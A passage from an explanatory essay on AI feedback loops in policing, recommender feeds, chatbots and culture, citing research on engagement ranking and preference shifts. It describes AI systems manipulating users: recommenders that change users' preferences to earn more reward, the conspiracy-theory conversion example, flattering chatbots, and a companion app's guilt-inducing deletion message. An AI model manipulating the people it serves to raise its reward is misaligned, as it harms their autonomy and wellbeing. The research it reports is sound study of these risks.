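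Researchers also disagree about the source of the bias. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found that current algorithms form biased feedback loops even from completely random crime data, and they blame the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues reply that only ten areas could receive police in that simulation, so some had to become hot spots, and that no hot spots formed once the researchers removed the feedback. The reply seems right about this experiment, but directing patrols based on random data is still a serious flaw in a model.

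Real patrols can also change how much crime there is. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that the police presence caused by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. This counteracts the runaway result in the urn model, because heavily patrolled areas then have fewer crimes for officers to record.

### Loops through people's judgements

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a bias could pass from people to an AI system and then to other people. First, 50 participants saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose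 "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays.

Next, a new group of 50 people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then did 300 trials in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers in these trials were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time overall, and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. They gave each initial answer before seeing the network's answer on that trial, so they were not simply copying it.

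The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When labels carry little information about the faces, a model can reduce its errors by choosing the more common label more often. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, both 53 per cent "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it chose "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

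In a control experiment, people replaced the network. They learned from the first group's answers and chose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. The next group saw their answers and showed no significant change. Participants' beliefs about the source of the answers also mattered. Those who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached only 55.3 per cent in the last block.

The researchers got a similar result with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing such pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. The choices of a control group who saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

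Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the final group's answers, so their experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing if the loop ran again. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. In another task, people adopted only part of an algorithm's bias. The algorithm overestimated the share of dots moving to the right by about 25 points, and this shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

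The evidence so far concerns judgements about faces, dots and jobs, but preferences have also been studied with mathematical models. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender built on the assumption that tastes are fixed, although its users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, it still learns what they like. But if it mostly repeats what has worked and seldom tries anything else, it can polarise their tastes. These results depend heavily on the assumed drift, and only field experiments can show how strong that drift is in real life.

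A feedback loop might even form within one long conversation. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the text it works from, so its past guesses about the user gradually affect its replies more than the user's latest message does. In Yao's example, a tired user keeps refusing to write a report, and the chatbot interprets each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. The paper is conceptual and has no data.

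### Loops through culture

A feedback loop can form across a whole culture when millions of people consult the same few language models and developers train the next models on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches existing beliefs until the alternatives fade and even false beliefs are hard to dislodge.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe, and the AI pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence. But it already includes their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Beliefs converge to the truth if

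(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and to a false value if the product is greater than one. The product describes one round trip. The AI's confidence reaches each person multiplied by λ₂, returns multiplied by λ₁, and adds up over N − 1 people. Above one, recycled confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and early errors stick. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

A "false value" is any value other than the exact truth, so a group that locks in to one may be only slightly wrong, as could happen if many people's early errors cancel out. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large group does not guarantee lock-in.

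The researchers then simulated the process with 100 agents, each run by a small language model, that repeatedly consulted an "authority" about a contested topic. The authority was another copy of the model and drew its views from the agents. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. This shows how lock-in could happen, but the researchers had told the agents to regard the authority as an expert, and the agents received no new evidence.

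One study looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models trained on newer human data narrow what people talk about, the trend in variety should turn downwards when the site switches to a new version. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in the trend at those dates, assuming that other influences change smoothly.

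On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches. Over longer periods, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A further analysis followed the most active users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

A new version of the model also differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from newer human data. Even a clean break in what people wrote at the switch dates would show only that the new version affected their writing, not that earlier users' influence on the model caused the change. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and ask for randomised trials.

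Experiments published in 2026 test parts of the loop. The best-supported part is that AI output narrows what people produce. According to *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), earlier studies found that AI help can improve each person's creative work while making the group's work more alike. The paper proposes that, before releasing a model, developers measure how much more its ideas resemble one another than unaided people's ideas do. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a large crowdsourcing study of story writing and hypothesis generation, found that groups can keep more of their variety if people work with the AI in finer steps and the AI agents differ from one another.

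*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups of identical language models, with no people, that could see accumulated recommendations. It tested how a group's past choices affected later ones without any retraining. The paper also cites a 2026 study of story revision in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. This difference is a reason to be careful with Qiu and colleagues' simulation, which used language models in place of all the people.

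When a feedback loop runs through training text, the number of different models seems to affect how quickly they deteriorate. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that models trained on AI output deteriorate faster when one kind of model dominates than when the models are varied. Making the models and datasets larger could worsen the decline when there was little variety. None of these experiments retrains a model on data from people it has influenced and then gives it back to them, as a full test of lock-in would require.

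### When loops die out

Whether a feedback loop dies out depends on how much of a change carries over from one round to the next. In the video example, each round adds half as much as the one before, so the process dies out. The conditions in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem and in the lock-in model also keep changes from growing with each round.

A loop that dies out can still leave a large effect. If each round's change is a fraction g of the previous one, the total change is the first change multiplied by 1/(1 − g). The video service's prediction first rose by 1, and with g at 0.5 the total rise was 2. With g at 0.9, it would have been 10.

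Information from outside the loop keeps the fraction down. Residents' reports do this in the urn model, and fact-checking might do it in the lock-in model. Random recommendations help because the system learns about items it would otherwise have stopped showing. People also correct themselves to some extent. Before any AI was involved, Glickman and Sharot's first participants chose "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in their first block and 52 per cent in later ones.

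### Telling a loop from a correlation

The share of trial stories in Ruth's feed and her clicks on them rose together. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would a trial that the whole city followed in March. To show a loop, the company needs evidence that the feed's output changed Ruth or her records, and that the changed data then altered what the feed showed next.

The company could get both from an experiment. It keeps the January mix of stories for a random half of readers and continues retraining the model for the other half. If clicks on stories about trials rise equally in both groups, something outside the feed is responsible. If they rise more in the retrained group, the company then shows everyone the same varied selection for a few weeks. If the two groups now choose alike, the difference came from what the feed had offered them. If the retrained group still prefers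 stories about trials, its readers have probably changed. Finally, the engineers train one copy of the model on each group's data and check whether the copies rank stories differently.

Both groups in this experiment still have a feed, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of introducing one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) identifies the same gap in Perdomo and colleagues' framework, which compares deployed models with one another but not with having no model. Measuring the effect of deployment requires a comparison group without the system.

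When researchers can't randomise patrols, an administrative change may substitute for an experiment. Jabri used a change in how PredPol drew the boxes that direct patrols. According to the summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), the program added residential and commercial burglary to the offences it counted, so patrols moved for a reason unrelated to any recent change in the neighbourhoods. A fall in crime where new boxes appeared is therefore good evidence that the patrols caused it. Demonstrating a feedback loop would also require showing that the records from those patrols changed where the program drew its next boxes.

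## Engagement as a measure of what people want

A feedback loop amplifies whatever a system's objective rewards, and for most feeds the objective is mainly engagement. One reason, the researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is that engagement is easy to measure. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users.

The other reason is money. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that advertising brings in the vast majority of social media revenue, so platforms need people to view or click on as many ads as possible. A subscription service earns the same fee from someone who watches one film a month as from someone who watches thirty, but the person who watches one is probably more likely to cancel.

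"Optimising for engagement" can mean several things inside a company. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes companies that set overall goals such as revenue or the number of daily users. Teams within them spend 6 to 12 months trying to get better results than in a comparison group of users who receive none of the team's new features. Companies use experiments of a week or two to decide whether to launch a particular change. The ranking formula contains predictions about single items, such as the chance of a click. Clicks are therefore a proxy both for what the company wants (people who keep coming back) and for what the user wants.

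### How one weight can reorder a feed

In August 2026, X released more of its ranking code, including the weights for different signals, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. Social Media Today reports a weight of about 20 for copying a post's link.

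Suppose Ruth also uses X. A friend posts a photo of a bicycle he has mended, and a columnist she follows writes that cyclists should keep off main roads. The model gives Ruth a 30 per cent chance of liking the friend's post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For the columnist's post, the chances are 2 per cent and 6 per cent. Ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

friend: 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.20

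columnist: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.31

The columnist's post ranks first. In the summer of 2026, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who follow back. Ruth's tastes and the model's predictions haven't changed, but the friend's score rises to 0.5 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.35, and his bicycle post moves to the top.

X made this change because of posts like the columnist's. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds and that the change cut it by an order of magnitude. Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but in JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the existing weight of 5, quadrupling it.

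The weights apply to predictions about what one viewer will do, not to counts of what other people have done. Some people mistakenly concluded that one report, with a weight of −234, cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking.

The score also counts how long the model predicts a user will look at a post. Each predicted second adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently leaving out signals of this kind, because people can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share.

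Some evidence suggests that replies pulled X's feed away from what its users valued. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts in 715 American users' feeds in September and October 2024 with each user's answers to a questionnaire on 19 values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. The conflict showed up in replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies caused the mismatch, though Bier's account of how the formula worked makes this more plausible.

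### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Ruth might answer the columnist every week and still wish he would disappear from her feed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled people like this mathematically. They compare such a user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping someone will take it away. A kind host who judges only by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl. Refilling it might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

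The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. The user views one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
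- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

At first the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives:

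expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results for different levels of moreishness are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
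| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a company kept making its feed more moreish (harder to stop using), use would double and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the most engagement gives the user no net benefit.

Suppose instead that the company improves its content, so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at zero. The user again views 10 items, but her net benefit is 10. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company cannot tell from it whether the user benefited a great deal or not at all.

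The company in this model sells no advertising and wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as a direct record of what they want. If the model is right, a charity that ran Ruth's feed and tuned it for clicks could make the same mistake. Advertising still matters because it gives a company less reason to look for the error.

Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping content may also be better. If value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the user's net benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5 and then falls. Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish. People spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have answered their question, but each part of the series is worth less to them.

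Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much a user can lose in that case. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs her at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the number of items she would view on the feed that was best for her. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a benefit of roughly 5.

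A company can look for signs that moreishness is driving its engagement. If fewer people visit but those who do stay longer, moreishness is a likely cause. The company can also suggest a break to users. Someone who is still interested will carry on, but someone who was scrolling on impulse may well leave. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

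Kleinberg and colleagues hold the user's tastes fixed, so their model cannot represent Ruth acquiring a taste for trials. They also assume that what users want on reflection is what they truly want, which someone who enjoys silly videos and feels guilty about them later might dispute.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users this question directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.

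Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to the other side. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

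The table gives the main differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
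| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers reported feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement ranking. The increase was largest for anger, at 0.27, compared with 0.12 for happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, on the theory that people return to what makes them feel good.

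Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, which by the standard of revealed preference means they liked it. When asked, they liked its choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. Because they still preferred the ranking overall, the results are better evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want than that it is a poor guide to what they want in general.

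The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and the feed's effect on how users felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

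This result counts against the idea that asking people what they want will fix the problem. It may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

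Asking about one tweet at a time may also miss part of what people want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the young adults it studied judged a news feed as a whole, considering, for example, its diversity and balance. Someone might want two in every ten posts to come from the other side without wanting any particular one of those posts.

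The audit has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, when normally they would scroll past many. And the engagement ranking had probably already affected the comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them and may learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. If so, the audit understates the ranking's full effect.

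### The case for engagement

People keep coming back to feeds that companies rank by engagement. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed, and over the next three months those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. On Twitter, a group that had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Cunningham and colleagues report that such differences last for months or years on several platforms, and that fewer people return when their feed isn't ranked by engagement. People probably get some benefit from the ranked feeds, since they keep returning to them for years.

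These experiments did not test engagement ranking alone, because the companies' normal feeds also contain many adjustments for quality. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent because the normal feed had measures against such content. The increase therefore does not show that engagement ranking favours trustworthy sources, and Cunningham and colleagues cite many other findings in which engaging posts were of lower quality.

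Surveys also have weaknesses. Few users see any given survey, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their accuracy can also differ between kinds of content, such as cats and politics. But a company can survey a random sample of users, whereas most clicks come from a small number of heavy users.

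The best argument for engagement is that if clickbait disappoints people, they should eventually leave, so a company that wants them to stay should learn to avoid it. Facebook found evidence of this when it removed some of the quality adjustments, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month these people were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

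When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. In 2012 the company had also switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, which reduced clicks at first and increased retention later.

So clickbait does reduce retention, but slowly. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change by running an experiment for a week or two. Based on experiments that short, Facebook would have kept the clickbait and YouTube would have kept the trashy videos. Companies would like to set their ranking weights to maximise long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues say this takes so many large, long experiments that platforms can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

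A feed can also retain a user while giving her little benefit. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user keeps visiting as long as her net benefit is above zero, so a feed that gives her a net benefit of 1 retains her just as well as one that gives her 5. She may even return to a feed that serves her badly because staying away would be worse, for example if all her friends are on the platform or the local news is available nowhere else.

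### Why a chatbot company might want more use

Chatbot companies also have reasons to want people to use their products more, but these reasons depend on how they charge. If a chatbot carries advertising, every extra message is another chance to show an ad. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to keep people subscribed, but not to keep them talking, because it pays for the computing power each reply uses. A company that charges by the amount of text earns more from a long answer even when a short one would do.

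Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, have an especially strong reason to encourage attachment because attached users are less likely to leave. Character.AI, one of the best-known, warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared", according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

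Karen Shen and colleagues examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. They found three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and seemingly endless question-and-answer sessions. Some posters felt anxious when they tried to stop, or deleted an app and then downloaded it again. Shen and colleagues name loneliness as one contributing factor, along with chatbot features such as instant replies and a tendency to agree with the user.

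Because the researchers chose posts about addiction, their study cannot show how common the problem is among chatbot users. It also doesn't compare designs, so it cannot show how much each feature contributes. Dongwook Yoon, the senior author, blames deliberate design decisions by some companies. The deletion message gives his claim some support, because somebody had to decide to include it. But the message is part of the app's interface, so it is not evidence of how Character.AI trained its model.

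A chatbot's agreeableness is harder to trace to a commercial motive. A developer might reward a model for longer conversations, and the model might learn that flattery prolongs them. Training on people's ratings can also produce flattery, even without a usage target. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but this does not by itself show that the company was trying to increase use.

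An internal target for daily users also would not show that a developer trained a model for engagement, because almost any company would like more customers and can pursue them with a faster app or better answers. Showing that would require evidence that the reward included session length, return visits or something similar.

A developer could also select for engagement without training for it, much as feed companies do with short launch experiments. Suppose it trains several versions of a chatbot only to give helpful answers, tries each on some of its users for two weeks, and releases the one that people use most. The engineers could truthfully say that no reward in training was based on engagement. But if the developer does this for every release, its chatbots will tend to become more engaging, whether or not they become more useful.

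## When an objective rewards changing the user

A feed tuned for clicks can get more of them from a user by finding stories that suit her better or by turning her into someone who clicks more. If changing her brings in more clicks than leaving her as she is, the objective rewards changing her, even if nobody at the company has thought of it.

### Influence without intent

It is easy to confuse four claims about a feed like Ruth's:

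- It influences her, so she would have turned out differently without it.
- Its objective contains an influence incentive, so every best strategy changes her.
- It has learned a strategy that depends on influence, so it would choose different stories if they had no effect on her later tastes.
- Somebody, or the system itself, intends the change.

A system can influence users, have an incentive to do so, and learn strategies for doing so without intending to. The recommender that Lankireddy and colleagues analysed treats users' tastes as fixed, so it cannot plan to change them, but it changes them anyway.

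An incentive does not require a plan either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. If random behaviour happens to change people, every best strategy changes them, so under their definition the objective contains an influence incentive. Other researchers would call this a side effect and keep the word "incentive" for cases where changing the person raises the score. Carroll and colleagues chose the wider definition because side effects can also do harm.

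### A model of people who change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function R stays fixed, which is a poor assumption if the rewards come from a person whose tastes can change.

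Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

S is the set of situations outside the person, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, so one action can change both the world and the person. The reward R(s, a, s′; θ) depends on θ, so the same person can judge the same event differently at different times. A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, so a change in θ could be a change in any of these.

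Anyone using the model has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Feeds normally use the response the user gives at the time, which adds up to

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It gives Ruth's feed full credit for whatever she clicks in December, even if those clicks would have dismayed her in January. They compare it with seven other objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

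### The conspiracy theory example

In the paper's main example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. Both score doing nothing at 0.

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, the total is

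−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

That is −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the system takes into account.

Carroll and colleagues say an objective contains an influence incentive if, under every optimal policy, the person's cognitive states change differently, or with different probabilities, than they would if the system did nothing. With a horizon of two steps, there is no incentive, because leaving Bob alone is one of the optimal policies. With a horizon of three or more steps, every optimal policy converts him.

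A stronger dislike would only delay this. If the original Bob scored the theories at −1,000, converting him would pay from the twelfth step.

Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result. It covers cases where the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and a particular action causes a permanent change from one state to the other. Suppose that after the change the system can earn a higher average reward per step than it ever could by leaving the person alone. Then, with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy causes the change. (Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.)

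Changing the user reduces the system's reward once and increases it at every later step. If the change loses C in reward and then gains g per step, the gains make up for the loss after C/g steps. Suppose the feed would lose 20 clicks by showing Ruth celebrity trials while they still bored her, then gain an extra 0.1 clicks a day once she became interested. It would recover the lost clicks after 200 days of those gains.

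The theorem does not imply that any real system optimizes that far ahead. Many systems also discount the future by multiplying each step's reward by a further factor γ, so all the later gains together are worth gγ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and one step a day, the extra clicks from Ruth would be worth 9.9, so changing her would never make up for the 20.

### Why short horizons are not a solution

Making these systems short-sighted would remove only some of the incentive to influence users. A feed optimized only for the next response isn't rewarded for accepting a worse result now to make the user more profitable later. But some influence raises the reward immediately, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait.

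In a version with made-up numbers, the feed earns 10 points on a day when it shows ordinary news to a reader who trusts it, and 12 when it shows her clickbait. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and the next day the feed earns only 5 points from ordinary news, which restores her trust, or 2 from more clickbait. A feed that maximizes only the current day's points shows her clickbait whenever she trusts it. It earns 12, 5, 12, 5 and so on, an average of 8.5, when ordinary news would have earned 10 every day. A feed that chose each morning to maximize its total over that day and at least the next would stick to ordinary news.

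The one-day objective contains an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because its best policy leaves the reader disillusioned and ordinary news would not. This conclusion depends on counting ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

A longer horizon therefore reveals long-term harms such as lost trust, but it also makes slow influence possible and gives it time to produce a net gain. In another of the paper's examples, influence is impossible in a single step. Over a longer period, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward per step eventually falling below zero. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step.

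| Planning horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 steps | −20 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

Influencing the user is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse policy for shorter or longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know this range cannot tell whether a longer horizon would make the system safer.

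The same horizon can also encourage one kind of influence and discourage another. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues consider the test a success. But they warn that a system that plans further ahead might learn to make the product addictive, which a short-sighted system could not do deliberately.

### Forecasting shifts before deployment

Before releasing a new recommender, a company might want to know how it would change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning this from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.

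Their method trains a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from the history so far. A fixed rule then predicts the user's next choice by converting those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones, so the network has to learn how preferences change without observing them.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers start from a user's actual history. The recommender offers some items, the network simulates the user's choice, and the researchers add that choice to the history as if it had happened. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for the user.

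They tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, that gradually shifted towards preferences the feed could satisfy more easily. The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact rules by which they changed. It also predicted fairly accurately how preferences would change under a random feed, which was not in its training data.

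The researchers then compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a longer period. They also trained another version of each with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They measured the shifts by how engaging the user's choices would have been to the person she was at the start, and to the person she would have become with a random feed.

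| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one by moving users to a part of the circle where their choices were more predictable. What they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-horizon recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

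The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent for the long-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company would probably disagree. The penalised recommender's high sum is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise that sum.

More usefully, the method still worked when the recommenders trained entirely on the network's simulated users. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised one at more than twice its true score.

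The researchers deliberately gave the long-horizon recommender something to exploit by making users in certain parts of the circle more predictable. The experiment therefore shows what can happen under those conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. A random feed is also only a rough stand-in for having no feed, since random stories influence people too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap instead of a penalty. Designers would limit both the total shift away from a baseline and the largest shift in any one step. A cap is stricter because under a penalty, a system can still cause a large shift if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. But a cap also needs a baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

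### Incentives that training can reveal

A short-sighted system may stop being short-sighted when its training method changes, even if its objective stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that improve their results by changing the data they receive, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the system would not learn the behaviour however long it trained. A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive by leading the system to learn the behaviour.

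They showed this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. They trained the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. With ordinary training it nearly always did.

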